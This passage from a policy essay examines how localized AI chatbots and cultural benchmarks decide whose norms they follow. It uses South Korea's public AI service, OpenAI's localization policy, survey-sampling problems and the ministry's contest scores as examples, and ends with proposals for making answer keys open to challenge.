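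These choices will soon affect ordinary users. South Korea plans to launch a public AI service on 15 December 2026, with a chatbot for government services such as taxation (AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, 2026). The new services run on domestic models (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026), but that doesn't determine whose norms they follow. *Calculating Political Bias in Korean Language Models* (Song and Song, 2026) found that Korean models' social and cultural positions vary widely, and that the differences are more closely associated with developer type and release period than with model size.

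Sometimes a company sets the answer key on a national dispute. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*, the telecoms company KT and Korea University built a safety benchmark of 14,135 items, some of them about Dokdo. South Korea controls these islets, and Japan claims them. An answer key could reward a model for stating South Korea's position or for explaining that the two countries disagree. Either would count as "reflecting the Korean context", but they suit different purposes.

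### What OpenAI allows

Most countries will adapt a foreign model rather than build their own, so the model's developer will help decide which norms it follows. OpenAI set out its policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). The company wants its models to respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values, and it is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

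OpenAI's policy prohibits some uses wherever anyone deploys its models, including persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and undermining human autonomy. It makes further commitments for products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In those products, localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it has to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. These further commitments don't cover a chatbot that a ministry builds on OpenAI's models, where a government would have most influence over the content.

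The policy settles only part of the marriage case. ChatGPT could adopt a more respectful tone towards the parents, but it couldn't misstate the law on consent, and the ban on undermining autonomy counts against helping the father to coerce his daughter. The policy leaves open whether ChatGPT should recommend the meeting, because that is neither a matter of tone nor a fact. It also doesn't say how to establish what a country's norms are. OpenAI mentions requests from governments and institutions, but a government may be a poor judge of norms on which its citizens disagree with it.

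### Asking the public

A developer or ministry could ask people whether they want AI to reflect their country's values. KorNAT asked Koreans only what their own opinions were and then which of two models' replies came closer to those opinions. A person can prefer a reply that agrees with them and still object to a public service taking sides.

OpenAI has come somewhat closer with pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. Early results led to some changes in the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

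A direct question could also mislead, because people tend to picture their own values when they hear "our country's values". Suppose that in the invented country, 80% of those who think parents should have a say in marriage want assistants to reflect national values, and 30% of everyone else do. Overall support would be 65% (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30), yet 70% of the people who reject the marriage norm would be against assistants reflecting national values. A better survey would name a specific use, such as a tax chatbot or private advice about marriage, and include a question about whether respondents would still want the assistant to follow the majority on a subject where they disagreed with it.

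Small minorities need separate attention because a random sample includes few of their members. For the second round of its contest, the South Korean ministry added a panel of citizens to rate the models. It drew 200 people at random, with quotas for gender and age, and 185 took part. A group that makes up 2% of the population would average fewer than four members on such a panel, with about a 2% chance of having none. KorNAT has more respondents, but each question received only 219 answers, so about four would come from the same group. Its survey was also limited to Korean citizens, which excluded foreign residents who pay Korean taxes and may use the new chatbot.

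Recruiting extra members of small groups would help. With 200 respondents from a group that makes up 2% of the population, researchers could report the group's answers separately, then weight them down to 2% in the national figure. But if the answer key uses only the national figure, a model that gives the minority's answer would still score almost nothing. The scoring has to use the separate results too, for instance by flagging questions on which the group strongly disagrees with the majority.

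### Contesting the result

The South Korean contest shows how much outsiders can learn from detailed results. On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that it had eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies, but withheld even the names of the category winners. It released the names two days later, after critics objected to secrecy in a publicly funded project, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). On 27 August Motif asked for the detailed results, the other teams agreed, and the ministry published them. This table adds up the scores in Kim's *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (2026).

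| Team | Benchmarks and experts (75 points) | Professional users (15) | Citizens (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 51.5 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 51.8 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 50.1 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 51.7 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Without the two user panels, Motif would have come second and LG would have been eliminated. Removing either panel alone would have left Motif last. Nobody outside the ministry could have worked this out from the original announcement. Motif objected that users might have favoured famous companies if they knew who had made each model. The scores can't show whether this happened, but repeating the evaluation with the names hidden from half the users would test it.

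Outsiders would need similar detail to contest a cultural answer key. They need to know when the answers were given and by whom, including where respondents live and which groups the recruiters couldn't reach. They also need the vote count for each option, broken down by group where the groups are large enough to protect privacy, and they need to know who chose the questions and paid for the work. Then a women's organisation could point out, for example, that the key's answers on marriage came mostly from men over 50.

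The rules for discarding answers matter as much, and they can have unintended effects. KorNAT's rules are unusually well documented. Lee and colleagues rejected anyone who hadn't answered at least one trick question and three versions of a repeated question, and each type appeared 10% of the time. Someone who answered ten questions had only about a 7% chance of seeing three versions of the repeated question. The rule therefore removed nearly everyone who stopped early, however carefully they answered, and favoured people willing to do long online surveys. Publishing the age, education and answers of rejected respondents would show whether this changed the answer key.

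Benchmark makers who need to keep some questions private could release a sample with complete voting records and let independent reviewers inspect the rest. Those reviewers should include members of the groups most likely to be harmed by labels set by majority vote.

Along with disclosure, someone must be responsible for answering objections. Motif was a competitor with money at stake, and the ministry answered it within a day. A religious minority that objects to an answer key usually doesn't have that kind of standing. China's standard requires providers to accept complaints from users and the public, and to set rules and a time limit for handling them. Benchmark makers could do the same for individual questions, and publish each objection and what they changed. Where a government relies on a benchmark, someone other than the benchmark's makers should hear appeals.
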